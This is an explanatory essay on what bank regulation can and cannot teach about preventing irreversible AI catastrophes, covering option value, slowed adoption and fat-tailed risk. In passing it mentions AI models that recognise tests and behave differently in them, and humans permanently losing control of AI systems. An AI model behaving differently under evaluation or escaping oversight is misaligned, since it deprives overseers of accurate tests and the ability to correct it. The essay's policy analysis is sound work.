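Some tools of bank regulation prevent failures only because people trust them to repair the harm afterwards. The FDIC insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank, so someone with $100,000 in an account has no reason to withdraw it on a rumour. The FDIC rarely has to pay because depositors believe it would. A promise to compensate the victims of an AI catastrophe would not prevent one in the same way, because the spread of a pathogen, for example, does not depend on whether people expect to be compensated.

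### Why a bank rescue works

A lender of last resort is a central bank that lends to sound institutions during a panic. The invented bank has 20 of government bonds, 80 of loans and capital of 6. After a rumour, its depositors ask for 30. The bank sells its bonds for 20 and needs another 10 by the evening. Its loans are good, but buyers in a hurry might pay only half their value, so it would have to sell loans worth 20 to raise 10. That loss of 10 would exceed its capital and make a sound bank insolvent.

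The central bank can instead lend the 10 and take some of the loans as collateral. It creates the money by crediting the bank's account, so it doesn't have to collect it from anyone. When the borrowers repay their loans, the bank repays the central bank, and nobody has lost anything. If the loans turn out to be bad, someone has to bear a loss, but the authorities can spread it. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the FDIC protected all their depositors and charged the cost, which it first estimated at about $16 billion, to other banks, mainly large ones.

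A bank rescue works because a loss of money can be reversed, a central bank can create more money, and many people can each bear a little of the loss. A depositor who gets $1,000 back a week late is hardly worse off. A loss of $33 billion can be shared among all Americans at about $100 each, but 33,000 deaths can't be divided into small losses that everyone shares.

AI has no lender of last resort, as Mehta concedes, so the safeguards already in place matter more. The nearest substitute might be an emergency shutdown, which works only on copies of the model that someone can still reach. Mehta also notes that Anthropic's 2023 safety policy included commitments to pause, which the company replaced in 2026 with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

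### When only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee give a third reason why AI agents have no equivalent of capital, besides the lack of a common unit and of interchangeable safeguards. Capital works only when money can later make good the loss, and nobody can take back a stolen dataset once the thief has copied it.

They turn this into a theorem about three kinds of safeguard: reviewing an agent's actions, reversing them or limiting their reach, and making them impossible. Their example is a customer-service agent that can make large, irreversible payments. In the worst case they consider, about 0.59% of sessions include such a payment of at least $50,000. The company will accept an average loss of $2,500 in the worst 1% of sessions.

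Sessions with an irrevocable payment would make up 59% of that worst 1%, so the average loss there is at least 59% of $50,000, or $29,500. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review and reversal have no effect on these payments, so the loss stays at nearly 12 times the company's limit no matter how much it spends on either. In their simulation, where many of the payments are much larger, the average loss is about $148,000. The cheapest acceptable design removes about 99% of the catastrophic actions from the agent's reach, although prevention is the most expensive safeguard per unit.

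If the irreversible losses alone exceed what a company will accept, detection and reversal cannot make the agent acceptable, so some prevention is necessary. A designer can check whether the losses exceed that limit before building anything. The figures are illustrative.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that review cannot intercept an act and nothing can reverse it, which leaves only prevention. Nagaraj and Lee accept that this assumption depends on how a particular system is built and is "not a universal law". If reviewers can block the act with probability q, the unavoidable loss falls to 1 − q times its former size.

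| Share of catastrophic payments that reviewers block | Average loss in the worst 1% of sessions |
|---|---|
| None | $148,000 |
| 50% | $74,000 |
| 90% | $14,800 |
| 98.3% | $2,500 |

Review can therefore replace prevention only if it almost never fails, which is difficult at scale. In another simulation, reviewers blocked 90% of the harmful actions they examined but could not examine every action. About one session in 1,500 still ended in a catastrophe, or about 660 catastrophes a year for a company that runs a million sessions a year.

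The assumption fits some AI dangers better than others. Someone who gets a model's help to design a pathogen still has to obtain the materials, and a DNA supplier can refuse the order. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can take them back. Preventing that kind of danger might mean withholding the weights or leaving certain biological data out of the training, which would also make the model less useful to vaccine researchers.

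The company in the example cannot recall the payments, but it can still compensate whoever lost the money, so the harm is also not irreversible in the strict sense. The theorem is about acts that nobody can stop or reverse. When people die, compensation fails too, so the case for prevention is stronger than these dollar figures suggest.

### The value of waiting

Prevention can be temporary. Later work on irreversible decisions builds on *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), which considers whether to develop a piece of wild land. A landowner who preserves the land this year can still build on it next year, but cannot restore the wilderness after building.

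Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose publication brings benefits of $10 billion a year for two years, but there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous and does $60 billion of net harm in the second year instead. By then, testing will have shown whether it is dangerous.

| $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 if safe (80%) | Year 2 if dangerous (20%) | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
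| Publish now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Waiting is better than publishing now. It gives up $10 billion of benefits in the first year, but it avoids the $60 billion of harm and still keeps half the benefits of a safe model. An analyst who compared only the first two rows would publish now. The argument doesn't depend on risk aversion, since every figure is an average.

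Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has this value only if the decision-maker learns more by waiting. If the year brought no new information, publishing in the second year would lose $4 billion on average, so the developer would never publish and would end up with nothing. Even with a test, waiting beats publishing now in this example only if the test would catch a dangerous model at least five times out of six. AI models that recognise tests and behave differently in them therefore weaken the case for a pause as well as the case for a release.

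The gain from waiting may also be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rica's forests in which the value of waiting mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. For AI, disagreement about the size of the danger may likewise matter more than the value of waiting.

### Slower adoption of a powerful technology

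Governments have options between a complete halt and immediate use everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can switch to a faster-growing technology that may prove harmful. In their example, a disaster has a 20% chance of ever happening and, if it does, comes after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched by then cannot switch back, and each suffers damage of one to five times its output.

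The best policy is to start with the sectors that would suffer the least damage and add others as years pass without a disaster. The estimated chance that a disaster is still to come falls from 20% to about 13% after ten such years, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because delay gives up a smaller share of its total value when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Acemoglu and Lensman discount future output at 4% a year, so a year's delay gives up about 1.4% of that value at the lower growth rate but only 0.2% at the higher one. This relies on the growth continuing indefinitely. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

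In the model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, a familiar externality. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use or barring it from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

Slow adoption limits the damage when a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology, as when an AI system gives bad advice in schools or courts. It would do little against an epidemic engineered with AI, which would also kill people in sectors that had never used the technology. To reduce that danger, a regulator would have to slow the development or release of the most capable models.

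Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however widely it uses the technology, though they accept that it may learn something from early use. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from use and from the passage of time. They recommend that the regulator cap how far a company can scale up a technology in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. They prove that, whatever the company knows or wants, this guarantees a result at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly, using the information it has.

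The order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing was a crude version of such a cap. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the regulator's own information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model a single company, which leaves out a rival in another country that ignores the limit.

### When the worst cases dominate the average

A regulator who uses averages also has to decide how to treat disasters that are extremely unlikely but extremely large. The economist Martin Weitzman studied this problem for climate change. The table shows two invented risks. Each time the harm grows tenfold, the chance falls 100-fold for the first risk but only fivefold for the second, which has a fat tail.

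| Harm ($ billion) | Chance, first risk | Adds to average loss | Chance, fat-tailed risk | Adds to average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

The average loss from the first risk settles at about $0.11 billion, and an analyst can safely ignore the bottom rows. For the fat-tailed risk, the four rows add up to $1.5 billion, and a fifth row, for a harm of $10,000 billion, would add another $1.6 billion, so the average depends almost entirely on how many rows the analyst includes.

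The international capital formula for banks ignores losses with a yearly chance below one in 1,000. The $1,000 billion disaster in the table falls just below that cutoff, at 0.08%, so a similar rule for AI would ignore the row that adds the most to the total.

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) argues that tails can stay fat even as people learn, because there is little data on rare events. It also concludes that this uncertainty can easily outweigh the discounting of future harm. Under the assumptions of its "dismal theorem", the expected loss has no upper limit and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down.

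William Nordhaus, another climate economist, was Weitzman's main critic. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Weitzman (2011) replied that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

The criticism applies more to assuming infinite losses than to taking extreme losses seriously. If the harm cannot exceed some very large sum, the average is finite, but the largest disasters can still account for most of it. Whether AI risk has a fat tail is unknown. A regulator should therefore check how much a decision changes when the worst outcome is included, and be suspicious of any single figure for expected harm.

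### Rules rebuilt after each crisis

Bank regulators have mostly learned from failures. The panic of 1907 led to the creation of the Federal Reserve in 1913, and the thousands of bank failures of the early 1930s led to federal deposit insurance. The Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s showed how little capital many large banks had, and the first Basel standard followed in 1988. Basel III was a response to the 2008 financial crisis. Each time, people survived with their institutions and records intact and could write better rules. The failures of about 500 American banks between 2008 and 2014 also gave supervisors a lot of data.

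After an AI catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, or left AI systems permanently beyond human control, regulators could not revise the rules. They would have to get the most important ones right beforehand, which bank regulators have never done.

Regulators can still learn from smaller failures, such as the break-ins of 2026. Weil's damages for near misses would make developers pay for some of them. Mehta proposes revising the categories of incident that labs report. The revisions would happen at least once a year, and sooner if a new kind of danger appeared, with Basel's successive versions as a precedent. But smaller failures are useful only if they have the same causes as the large ones. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had 18 years of mortgage records and still did not foresee the coming crisis.

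Regulators may also have little time to act. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that if AI speeds up its own development, several generations of progress could fit into a short period while laws and regulators lag behind. In banking, the last parts of Basel III were still not in force in the United States 18 years after the financial crisis.

### Harm that money can repair

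Many AI disasters would be large but not irreversible. For these, much of the second half of the banking toolkit still applies.

| Disaster | What money or repair could restore | What would be lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops card payments for a week | Nearly all the financial losses | Little |
| An attack wipes hospitals' records | Computers, and any data with a safe backup | Patients who died during the disruption |
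| An engineered epidemic | Lost income; vaccines could limit further spread | Everyone who had already died |
| Humans permanently lose control of AI systems | Nothing anyone could count on | The ability to correct the mistake |

Reserves, insurance and emergency plans are therefore worth having, since the disasters in the top rows may well be the more likely ones. These measures do nothing for harm of the kind in the last row. In the middle rows, how much of the harm becomes permanent depends on how fast the response is.

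Safeguards against repairable disasters may also prevent some of the worst ones. A developer that protects its weights because a theft could lead to costly lawsuits also keeps the weights from someone who wants to build a weapon. In the earlier example, the $3 billion precaution saved the developer's owners only $0.25 billion a year. Suppose it also halved the risk of a $40 billion accident, which the developer could pay for in full. The owners would take the precaution if the yearly chance of such an accident were at least one in seven.

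That chance is high, so the overlap helps most when a precaution is cheap or smaller accidents are common. It doesn't help when smaller accidents and catastrophes have different causes. For example, a developer could eliminate false statements and copyright claims without making its model any less useful to a terrorist.

Another reply is that financial crises do permanent damage too. People who lost their jobs in the 2008 crisis never got those working years back, and the rescue tools did nothing to repair that loss. This similarity is a reason for more prevention in banking, not for relying on rescues in AI. The economy also survived 2008 and kept producing, which made repair possible for most people.

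### What delay costs

Delay can itself cause irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for an AI-designed drug. The OECD similarly notes that climate damage builds up while governments wait for better science. Caution can also discourage work that nobody meant to stop. Gans (2024), a paper on the best rate of AI adoption, cites a study that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

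This reply is strong when the possible harm is limited. In the two-year example, waiting is better only if the chance of danger multiplied by the harm exceeds the year of benefits lost. With benefits of $10 billion and harm of $60 billion, the chance has to be above one in six. If the harm were $60 trillion, a chance above one in 6,000 would be enough. Nobody can say with confidence whether the risk from a given model is nearer one in 100 or one in 100,000, so people who agree about the benefits can still disagree completely about a delay.

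A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by making its decision reversible. Gans (2024) recommends this in a commentary for Project Syndicate, as a kind of insurance that still lets society have the benefits. Suppose the developer in the two-year example keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, producing $8 billion in benefits in the first year. In the second year, it publishes the weights if the model has proved safe, or switches the model off if it has proved dangerous. The average total is $16 billion, twice the result of waiting. But this assumes that the danger becomes apparent before it does serious harm. If the first misuse could start an epidemic, the developer would have to find the danger before giving anyone access.
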